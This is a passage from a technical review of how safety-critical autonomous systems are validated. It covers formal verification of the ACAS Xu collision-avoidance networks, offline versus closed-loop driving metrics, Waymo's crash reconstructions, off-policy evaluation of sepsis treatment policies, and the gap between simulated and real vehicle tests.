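The project still had an advantage that most academic proofs lack. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) report in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that their work was part of the system's development and that they passed the counterexamples to its designers. The safe regions also don't depend on the table, so the designers can reuse them for each new version. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) later extended the proofs to hybrid games, which describe players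 with opposing aims, in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*.

### Ten properties of the networks

The drone networks became well known through *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which used them to demonstrate a new verification algorithm. The paper checked ten properties of single outputs, in 171 combinations of a property and a network. The algorithm proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on five.

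| Property | Networks | Proved | Violated | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: the network orders a turn | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: the network orders a turn | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
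| 5, 6, 9, 10. The network gives one particular advisory in a given region | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A violated property isn't always a fault. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was an error. The network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate, so they planned to retrain it.

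Proving a property doesn't always mean the aircraft will be safe. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and the two aircraft are flying towards each other at 960 ft/s or more each. They meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves the drone about 20 feet sideways. Two aircraft at the same altitude would have a near collision even though the network's advisory satisfies the property.

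Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, with safeguards that Katz and colleagues admit don't guarantee soundness. They suggested producing proofs that a separate program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is an attempt to make such proofs smaller, and it uses these networks as one of its six test cases.

The ten properties are still a standard benchmark. Ladner and colleagues apply the first four to all 45 networks, which gives the 186 problems mentioned earlier. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict on property 2 with bounds on the probability that a random input violates it. It describes the property as forbidding a network from ranking "clear of conflict" as the best advisory, but Katz and colleagues forbade only ranking it as the worst, which makes far more sense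 when the intruder is distant and slow.

### Millions of simulated encounters

Julian and colleagues tested their single large network in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with sensor noise and varied flight paths. The probability of a near collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table. They attribute the improvement to the network interpolating more smoothly between the table's states.

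The 45 small networks were tested separately on 10 million encounters. Their first version had 25% more near collisions than an updated table. Julian and colleagues then removed a penalty that caused sudden jumps in the scores, and changed the training to account for the system's in-flight adjustments to the scores. The final version had 1.451 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.472 for the table. If every encounter counts equally, that is a difference of about 21 near collisions out of about 1,470, which is less than the random variation in either count. The result supports the claim that the networks are about as safe as the table in these encounters, but not that they are safer.

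### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that a drone that follows the networks from start to finish can't be led into a collision, which neither the ten properties nor the average risk establishes. Their method computes backward reachable sets for a version of the system that rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to the network.

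1. Place the intruder at the origin, flying east, and divide all near-collision states into cells. The first attempt used cells 500 feet wide, with speed ranges of 100 ft/s and heading ranges of 1.5°. With the possible last commands and two kinds of vertical motion, this gave 1,267,200 cells.
2. For one cell, compute exactly which states lead into it one second later under its last command.
3. Round these earlier states to the grid. Run the network on each rounded state, once for every advisory that could have come before, and keep the states for which the network gives the required command.
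4. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart in one of the kept states, they are outside the system's range. The program has then found a complete path from a valid start to a collision.
5. Otherwise, go back another second from the kept states. If no states are left, no path leads to that cell.

The program only has to run the networks, so their size and internal structure hardly matter. When it finds a path to a collision, it reruns the encounter from the same starting state with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft then miss each other, it repeats the search on a finer grid.

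Bak and Tran made the conditions as easy as possible for the drone. Its sensors are perfect, it follows every command instantly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions are too idealized for a proof of safety to establish much about real flights, but a collision under them is strong evidence against the networks, because a bad sensor, a slow response or an unpredictable intruder can't have caused it.

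With the original networks, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, the drone was flying at 114 ft/s and had already crossed the path of a much faster intruder behind it. When the aircraft were 54,540 feet apart, the network commanded a right turn, and further right turns brought the drone back into the intruder's path. The two aircraft ended up 254 feet apart. The recorded positions and speeds imply that they would have passed about 4,260 feet apart if the drone had flown straight.

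Another collision happened after 159 seconds, with an intruder flying at only 390 ft/s. A few seconds before impact, the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the drone, so the network's input jumped from −180° to +180°. At the same moment, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. Designers could fix this by representing the bearing differently.

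### Random simulation under the same assumptions

To see whether ordinary testing would have found these failures, Bak and Tran ran 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. They repeated this 100 times with both aircraft at the same altitude and 100 times with changing vertical separation.

| | Same altitude | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe paths per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
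| Fastest drone in any random collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest drone in a collision found by the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

When the aircraft were at the same altitude, random simulation was enough to show that the networks are unsafe. When their vertical separation was changing, about 93% of batches would contain no collision, because the aircraft must reach the same horizontal position and the same height at the same moment. Even 150 million runs of each kind produced no collision at the extreme speeds in the last row.

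Most of the random collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, with average speeds of 133 and 998 ft/s at the same altitude. The paper's text reverses this, but its figures are clear. The slowest intruder in the same-altitude collisions flew at 928 ft/s, so random testing would have suggested that slower intruders are harmless, but the backward search had already found the collision at 390 ft/s.

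### A proof for fast drones

Since slow drones were in the most danger, Bak and Tran next restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and halved the grid spacing for position and speed. This time the proof succeeded, covering 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes. The system was unsafe again between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, where the original networks produced a near collision at 964 ft/s.

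The proof applies only to the version with rounding. For example, the grid might give the network a distance of 20,125 feet whenever the true distance is between 20,000 and 20,250 feet. The proof then checks the network's command at 20,125 feet, but the original network might give a different command at 20,010 feet. One different command changes the drone's position a second later, and therefore every later input. A finer grid makes such differences rarer but doesn't rule them out. The search replays each collision on the original networks, so it can show that they are unsafe, but it can't prove that they are safe.

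Developers could avoid this problem by installing the rounding step in the aircraft, so that the proof covers the system in use. Bak and Tran suggest this as a route to certification, although it would make the advisories slightly worse. The proof would still be incomplete, because it checks the separation only once per second, and two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft/s can cross the whole danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that standard techniques could cover the time between checks. The speed range is also of little practical use, since 1,000 ft/s is already faster than airliners cruise.

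Earlier closed-loop proofs covered the networks without rounding, but for simpler problems. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved the safety of two simplified systems inspired by ACAS Xa and Xu. Bak and Tran report that the proof for the horizontal system took 227 processor-hours with both aircraft at fixed speeds. Their own method handled the same speeds with the larger networks in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, a roughly hundredfold reduction in processor time. Julian and Kochenderfer's method can allow for sensor errors and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran's proof leaves out. Clavière and colleagues analysed the original 45 networks, but according to Bak and Tran only for small sets of starting states.

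### Why the other checks missed the wrong turn

Each question was narrow, as the drone that turned back into the intruder's path shows. Jeannin and colleagues asked which vertical advisories are safe, so their proof does not apply to a network that orders turns.

Katz and colleagues came surprisingly close to checking this case when they proved property 6 for the network that produced the first wrong turn. The property requires the network to output "clear of conflict" for intruders between 12,000 and 62,000 feet away and more than 40° off the drone's nose. The distance, bearing and speeds in the wrong-turn case are all within the property's limits. But the property covers only intruders whose heading is within 0.3° of exactly opposite to the drone's, and here the headings differed by 17°. The proof was correct but did not cover this case.

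Julian and colleagues studied how often near collisions happen in a modelled airspace. A collision that the system causes can go unnoticed in that rate if the system prevents several others. Developers could separate the collisions the system caused from those it failed to prevent by rerunning every simulated collision with the system switched off.

Neither Bak and Tran's search nor their uniformly sampled runs estimate how likely a collision is in real airspace. That would require records of how drones and the aircraft around them fly.

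## What recorded data can show about a new system

Records of real traffic and real patients include events that nobody would have thought to put into an environment model. But they show what happened while someone else, usually a human driver or a doctor, was making the decisions. Developers of driving systems mostly use such a log in these ways:

- *Open-loop scoring*: they feed the recorded sensor data to the new system and compare each output with what the recorded driver did.
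- *Resimulation*: they rebuild a logged scene in a simulator and let the new system act in it, while the other road users either repeat their recorded movements or react according to a model.
- *Fitting*: they use the log to estimate part of the environment model, such as how other drivers behave.

### Where a log stops being valid

Suppose a recorded driver travelling at 20 m/s starts braking at 6 m/s² when an obstacle is 60 m away. A new system would start braking equally hard at 50 m, half a second later. Two seconds after the driver starts braking, the log shows the obstacle from 32 m away, with the car moving at 8 m/s. With the new system, the car would be 27 m away and moving at 11 m/s, and the log has no image from that position at that moment. A driver behind might also have reacted differently to brake lights that came on half a second later.

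Open-loop scoring avoids this problem by returning the system to the recorded position after every output, but this prevents it from showing how errors add up. For example, two systems might both steer in a direction that is always wrong by 1°, one alternating between left and right every tenth of a second and the other always erring to the left. Their average error size is the same, but at 10 m/s the first stays within about 2 cm of its path, while the second drifts 1.7 m in ten seconds unless it corrects itself. A log of good driving doesn't test whether it would, because the log contains almost no images from a car that is out of position.

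### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 neural networks to steer a simulated car from camera images, while an expert program controlled the speed. They then compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed in a town it had not seen.

The correlation between squared steering error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect linear relation). Two of the networks had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. These crashes came from brief, large errors that hardly affected the average.

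Better data raised the correlation between offline scores and driving performance more than better formulas did. When Codevilla and colleagues added recordings from two cameras pointing 30° to either side, which resemble the view from a car that has strayed, the correlation rose to 0.77. Counting only large errors on the original recordings raised it to 0.65. They calculated these figures after discarding the half of the networks with the worst offline scores. This probably lowers the correlations, but developers mostly have to choose among the better systems.

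The improved formulas performed worse in harder tests. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared 82 variants of a newer driving network on longer routes, using a score that combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. The formula that had reached 0.65 now reached 0.22. Their own measure, which gives more weight to moments when the network's output is uncertain, reached 0.69. It also combines several kinds of error with optimised weights, so part of the gain may come from fitting those weights to the networks tested. On longer drives with a radio-controlled car, a plain average of steering and throttle errors predicted the driving score better than the new measure.

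### Scoring the consequences instead of the resemblance

A system can drive well without copying the recorded driver, for example by changing lanes a second later. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built from real recordings, therefore scores what a planned path would lead to. The planner receives one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds. A simple simulation then carries out the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

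N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P)/12

where N is 1 if the car causes no collision, D is 1 if it stays on the road, and T, C and P measure time to collision, comfort and progress. Causing a collision can reduce the whole score to zero. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes this as open-loop evaluation, because the planner never sees the results of its plan.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second stage. Before any planner is tested, a program reconstructs each scene in 3D and renders camera images from other positions the car might occupy four seconds later, up to 2 m to either side of the recorded path. The planner then makes a new plan from each position. Positions close to where its first plan ended count the most, with weights that fall off over about 30 cm. The second stage therefore tests whether a planner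 that drifts left can recover.

Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with a closed-loop simulator's score, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage score. The distance between planned and recorded paths had almost no correlation with the simulator's score. But these planners received exact positions and maps instead of camera images, so the comparison supports the choice of positions and weights but not the realism of the rendered images. Cao and colleagues also chose the weights partly by how well different versions correlated with the closed-loop score.

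*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlation, but from the smallest sample. It uses published results for eight driving systems on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short simulated routes. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.90. With only eight systems, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. A system's closed-loop score can also vary by about 5 points between runs.

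| Study | Systems | Score computed from the log | Size of correlation with closed-loop driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | 45 | Squared steering error | 0.39 |
| Codevilla and colleagues | 45 | The same, with side cameras | 0.77 |
| Aich and colleagues | 82 | Uncertainty-weighted error | 0.69 |
| Cao and colleagues | 83 | Consequences, one stage | 0.83 |
| Cao and colleagues | 83 | Consequences, two stages | 0.89 |
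| Wang and colleagues | 7 | Distance from the recorded path | 0.36 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 | Consequences, one stage | 0.90 |

The NAVSIM collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop driving, compared with 0.83 for the progress score. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, so there was little difference between them to compare.

Wang and colleagues also note that SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in closed loop. They blame penalties for driving too slowly, but this explanation doesn't fit their data. The version of the closed-loop score they used leaves out those penalties, and two systems that made less progress than SafeDrive in NAVSIM beat it in closed loop.

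Researchers also disagree about whether it matters that recorded traffic can't react. Wang and colleagues argue that replay makes aggressive manoeuvres look safe, since a car that the system cuts off continues as recorded. *NAVSIM* reports that switching the closed-loop simulator from replayed to reacting traffic had little effect on the correlation between the benchmark's scores and the simulator's. However, the reacting vehicles followed a simple car-following rule, so the result is weak evidence about drivers who swerve or panic.

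The main limitation for validation is that a correlation only helps to rank systems. The planner with the best score of eight may still crash far too often, and these studies don't show how to convert a score into a failure probability. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating such scores as proxy evidence and reporting them with the results of a closed-loop test in which traffic reacts to the planner.

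### Putting a new driver into old crashes

Most logged driving is uneventful, so Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, studied fatal crashes instead. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), they looked at all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and obtained usable records for 91. They then left out motorcycles, heavy vehicles, vehicles with trailers, roads with limits above 45 mph and places without a suitable map. This left 72 crashes, with 91 vehicles whose drivers Waymo's software could replace, one at a time.

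An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who had commissioned the work or why. For each vehicle, the researchers timed the start so that Waymo's car and the other party would reach the collision point together if neither took evasive action. Otherwise, a car that obeys the speed limit might arrive seconds after the danger has passed, and the simulation would not test its reactions. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

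| Role of the replaced vehicle | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the unexpected move that led to the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Had to respond to someone else's move | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The result of 52 out of 52 shows that the software would not have repeated these particular human mistakes, but it is less impressive than it looks because many of these cases only required the car to stop at a red light, wait for a gap or stay in its lane.

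The responding role is a harder test, but the original drivers in that role are a weak standard of comparison because some may have been distracted or drunk. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, therefore added a reference model of human collision avoidance. In the 16 cases where a conflict developed, Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the reference model by 84%, so the reference model achieved most of the software's improvement over the original drivers.

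The simulations assume that the other party takes no evasive action. Scanlon and colleagues call this generally conservative, because real drivers often brake before a collision. That seems right for most of these crashes, although swerving can also make a crash worse. The simulations model the sensors' range and delays but not hardware faults, and every simulated road was dry.

Another Waymo study relies more on predicting people's behaviour. When a test driver takes over from the software, engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes using a model of nominal human behaviour to infer what other road users would have done. But *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) points out that collisions often result from behaviour that isn't nominal, and that such simulations can predict only what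 could have happened. Some simulated collisions might not have occurred, and some simulated near misses might have been collisions.

The selection of cases limits the fatal-crash study more than any assumption about other drivers. The study includes only situations in which human drivers crashed, so it can estimate how many of those deaths the software would have prevented, but not how many new deaths it would cause. For example, if the software sometimes brakes hard for a plastic bag and causes a pile-up, no reconstruction of a human crash will reveal it.

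### Reweighting records made under another policy

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new decision rule, or policy, would perform from records made under a different one, without simulating anything. It applies importance sampling to real records. Suppose the recorded policy b chose action a in state s with probability b(a | s), and the new policy would choose it with probability π(a | s). The probability of a whole record under either policy is a product of these choices and of the world's responses to them. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel, and the weight of a record is

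w = π(a₁ | s₁)/b(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_T | s_T)/b(a_T | s_T).

The estimate is the average of wG over all n records, where G is the outcome, for example 1 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise. The calculation needs no model of the patient's body or of the traffic.

Suppose a hospital gave a drug to a random 20% of 1,000 patients, and 160 of those 200 survived. The new policy would give the drug to everyone. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each untreated patient a weight of 0, so the estimated survival rate is 160 × 5/1,000 = 80%.

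A cautious hospital would also want to know how low the true rate might be. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calls the task of computing such a lower bound *high-confidence off-policy evaluation*. One version, which *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses, subtracts two terms from the estimate:

√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7B ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

Here V is the sample variance of wG, B is the largest possible value of wG, and 1 − δ is the confidence. In the example V is 3.36 and B is 5, so at 95% confidence the two terms are 15.7 and 4.3 percentage points, and the hospital can claim a survival rate of at least 60%.

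### Twenty decisions in a row

The method becomes unreliable when each record contains many decisions. Suppose doctors chose between two treatments at random 20 times for each patient, and the new policy always picks the same treatment in a given state. A record is usable only if all 20 choices match the policy's, which happens on average once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) records. That record then has a weight of 2²⁰.

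With a million records, there is a 39% chance that none match, and the estimated survival rate is then 0%. If exactly one matches and that patient survived, the estimate is 105%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this introduces some bias but can greatly reduce the variance. With a single matching record, however, the estimate is either 0 or 100%.

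The lower bound is useless here because its last term alone is about 9, or 900 percentage points. If the true survival rate is 80%, bringing the bound within ten percentage points of the estimate would take around 800 million records. Thomas and his co-workers developed a tighter bound that cuts off very large values of wG. Because outcomes are never negative, this can only lower the average, so the lower bound remains valid. This helps when a few extreme weights spoil an otherwise informative sample, but here the extreme weights contain all the information.

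Fewer records match the new policy throughout when the two policies differ more. If the recorded doctors made the new policy's choice 90% of the time, 12% of records would match at all 20 steps, and each would have a weight of only about 8. Off-policy evaluation is therefore much better suited to checking a small change to an existing policy than a completely new one.

### Adding a model to the records

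The alternative is to fit a model to the records and run the new policy in it. This uses every record, but any error in the model carries over into the estimate. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) measures uncertainty by refitting the model to many random resamples of the data and noting how much the estimate varies. But if the form of the model is wrong, all the refitted models can be wrong in the same way.

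A *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and corrects it using the weighted records. Suppose a model predicts 75% survival with the drug, but 80% of the 200 treated patients survived. The correction is the average of w × (outcome − prediction) over all 1,000 patients, which is 5 × 200 × 0.05/1,000 = 5 percentage points, so the estimate is again 80%. Its standard error is 2.8 points, compared with 5.8 without the model, because the weights now multiply only the prediction errors. The estimator is correct on average, at least in large samples, if either the model or the weights are right.

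Over 20 steps, a doubly robust estimator can correct the model's prediction one step at a time. About 1,000 of a million records still match after ten steps, which is enough to correct large errors. Only about one still matches after all 20, so the estimate for the later steps depends almost entirely on the model. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) avoids the weights and computes bounds from a function that predicts the future outcome of each action. These bounds can be much tighter, but they are guaranteed only if the function belongs to a chosen class of sufficiently smooth functions.

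### What more data can't supply

*Overlap* means that, in each kind of state, the recorded policy sometimes took the actions the new policy would take. Suppose doctors always gave a drug to critically ill patients, and half of those patients died. No record shows what happens to critically ill patients without the drug. A new policy that withholds it matches only the records of patients who were never critical, nearly all of whom survived. An estimator that divides by the sum of the weights therefore gives the new policy an excellent score.

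The method also assumes that no unrecorded cause influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. In the next example, half the patients are severely ill, but the records don't show which ones.

| | Share who got the drug | Survival with it | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Mildly ill | 10% | 95% | 90% |
| All patients, as recorded | 50% | 63.5% | 86% |

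The drug helps both groups. Treating everyone would lead to 77.5% survival and treating nobody to 70%. But off-policy evaluation uses the bottom row and estimates 63.5% for treating everyone and 86% for treating nobody, because the doctors gave the drug mainly to people who were already likely to die. Data from more patients would reduce the random error in these estimates but not the bias. The same can happen with driving logs if a driver braked because of something the sensors didn't record, such as a glance from a pedestrian.

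Developers who control the recorded policy can satisfy both assumptions by making it choose at random among acceptable actions and logging the probabilities, but hospitals and human drivers don't do this.

### Treatment policies for intensive care

Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with repeated doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to compute dosing policies from hospital records, and many have judged those policies by off-policy evaluation.

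According to *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), the methods researchers used to justify their learned policies have sometimes also given a high estimated value, relative to current practice, to a policy of giving no drugs at all. The paper attributes such results to confounding by severity. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a learned policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis. Confounding could produce this recommendation too, since the sickest patients get the most treatment and die most often.

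*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes the problem to poor overlap between the policy's choices and the doctors'. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from critical patients, so evaluating a policy that always withholds it gives most of the records that end in death a weight near zero, which effectively removes those deaths from the estimate.

Researchers also have to estimate how likely the doctors were to make each choice, because nobody knows the true probabilities. If they estimate 0.4 at every step when the true probability is 0.5, the weight of a 20-step record is about 87 times too large. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, says the quality of the evaluation depends critically on these estimates.

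Researchers have responded to the criticism in different ways. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* omits statistical off-policy evaluation and calls for methods suited to critical care. In *Trajectory Inspection*, clinicians review the courses of illness that a model predicts under the new policy. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) still describes the records as very promising, provided researchers evaluate policies carefully, and suggests ways to reduce the errors.

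Review by clinicians seems the most useful of these for catching an absurd policy, because a doctor can see at once that an untreated patient in shock should not be recovering, but it doesn't yield a survival rate. When an estimator can favour giving no drugs, a high off-policy value is at most a reason to consider a clinical trial.

### Traffic simulators learned from logs

The third use of a log is to fit the environment model. For traffic, this means training a neural network to move simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians the way real ones do. Unlike a replay, the network can respond when the new system does something the recorded driver didn't.

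*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard test of such networks. It defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, which is stricter than producing one plausible future. For each logged scene, the simulator receives one second of history and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. A program estimates how likely the recorded behaviour was under those versions, using nine quantities that include speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions. For example, if a car moves at close to its recorded speed in about three-quarters of the versions, the simulator scores about 0.75 for speed. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that the overall result, between 0 and 1, is a weighted average over quantities and scenes, with extra weight for collisions.

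*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a realism score of 0.653 for SUMO, a traffic simulator that uses hand-written rules. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares two kinds of learned simulator. A network trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755. Networks that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.725 but collided less often. A developer who chose between these two by realism score would therefore get the simulator with more collisions, which a safety estimate is supposed to count correctly.

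A high average is also weak evidence that a simulator reproduces rare behaviour. Suppose one scene in 10,000 contains a driver who does something dangerous, such as running a red light, and a simulator never produces it. Scoring zero on those scenes would lower the simulator's average by at most 0.0001, which is 1/300 of the difference between the two learned simulators. But those drivers may cause most of the crashes the new system will face.

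The test set is also too small to contain many such events. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023) reports that it has 44,920 scenes of 9.1 seconds each, or about 114 hours. Even if every scene had the maximum of 128 simulated road users and all of them were drivers, the set would cover about 14,500 hours of driving. At the American rate of traffic deaths per mile and a speed of 25 miles per hour, one death occurs in about 3.7 million hours of driving.

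*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a generator trained directly on crashes, and compares its output with records of real crashes instead of ordinary traffic. The comparison covers the mix of 16 crash types, drivers' reaction times and how hard they brake. CrashSim matches the real crashes more closely than competing generators do. This is evidence about what crashes look like, not how often they happen, so developers still need crash rates from another source to estimate a failure probability. The recorded crashes also involved vehicles already on the road, and a new system may provoke different ones.

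## Comparing simulation with tests on a real vehicle

A simulator can match recorded traffic closely and still give the wrong result for a particular car. Running the same test in the simulator and on a real vehicle checks for this directly. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. A *false alarm* is a failure that happens only in the simulator, and it wastes engineers' time. *False confidence*, which is more dangerous, occurs when the system passes in simulation but fails in reality.

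Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 132 compared simulation with reality directly, but only 34 of the 235 reported safety outcomes such as collision rates, and only eight reported pass/fail results or how often the system disengaged. Most measured something less closely tied to whether the car passes, such as how well a detector works on simulated images. An unrealistic image may not change what the car does, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car brakes at the last moment.

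### Taking simulated failures to a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They varied the pedestrian's starting delay (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before the pause (4 to 7 m) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 m from the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so the rule allowed it to come within about 0.4 m of the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead.

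The researchers built a detailed simulation of part of a test site in California and ran the car's real driving software, Apollo, in it. Of 1,294 randomly drawn cases, 2% were unsafe. They then chose seven cases to test on the track: two failures (F1 and F2), three safe cases with timings close to those of failures (M1 to M3), and two safe cases surrounded by other safe cases (S1 and S2). A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set this up and another half day for about 25 runs.

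| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

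On the track, five of the eight runs of cases that had failed in simulation were unsafe, including one collision, and 14 of the 15 runs of cases that had been safe in simulation were safe. If the simulated and real outcomes were unrelated, agreement at least this strong would have a probability below 1%. But with so few runs, the exact 95% intervals are wide, from 24% to 91% for the five in eight and from 68% to 99.8% for the 14 in 15. Even these intervals are too narrow for a claim about new cases, because the eight runs repeat only two cases.

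In the one unsafe run among the safe cases, a run of case M3, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. M3 was the second-safest of the seven cases by distance in simulation. Fremont and colleagues had labelled it marginal because cases with similar timings failed, and here that label predicted the result better than the robustness value did. Robustness was also a poor measure of danger on the track, since the collision happened at a centre distance of 2.06 m, while the runs at 1.58 and 1.94 m had no collision. A car is longer than it is wide, so a pedestrian beside it can be closer to its centre than one hit by its front.

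A simulated failure can also recur on the track for a different reason. Fremont and colleagues replayed the data and concluded that F1's collision happened because Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In F1's other unsafe run, Apollo detected the pedestrian but kept switching between yielding and going first. If the simulated failure had a single cause, at least one of these runs failed for another reason. Developers who fix only the fault they found in simulation could then miss a fault that caused a failure on the track.

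The simulator could miss most real failures even though 14 of the 15 simulated safe cases tested on the track were safe, because simulated safe cases outnumber simulated failures by about 50 to one. Suppose five-eighths of the simulated failures are real, which is 1.25% of all cases. If only 2% of the simulated safe cases fail on the track, they add another 1.96%, and the simulator has missed most of the real failures. Fifteen runs can't rule out a failure rate of 2% among these cases, or even 30%. By the rule for trials with no failures, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take runs of 299 randomly chosen simulated safe cases, all of them safe on the track. At this team's pace, that is about six days on the track for a single scenario.

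### When a result about the simulator carries over

Developers can tolerate an imperfect simulator if the safety margin is large enough. Suppose the simulated braking car always stops with at least 3 m to spare, and the real car's position never differs from the simulated one by more than 1 m. The real car then has at least 2 m to spare. This is the idea of *conformance*. If every real trajectory stays within a known distance of a simulated one, a specification that holds in simulation with a margin larger than that distance also holds in reality.

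The distance has to allow for timing. A real car that does everything half a second later than the simulated one may be 10 m away from it at 20 m/s, though it follows exactly the same path. The *Skorokhod distance* between trajectories x and y therefore allows time to stretch:

d(x, y) = min over r of max{ max |r(t) − t|, max ‖x(t) − y(r(t))‖ }

Here r matches each moment of one trajectory to a moment of the other without changing their order, and the inner maxima are taken over all times t. Strictly, the outer minimum is an infimum. The delayed car is at a distance of 0.5 because it is half a second late. A distance of 5 means that even the best matching leaves a difference of 5 m or 5 seconds somewhere. A rule with a deadline must be met with a margin in time as well as in space.

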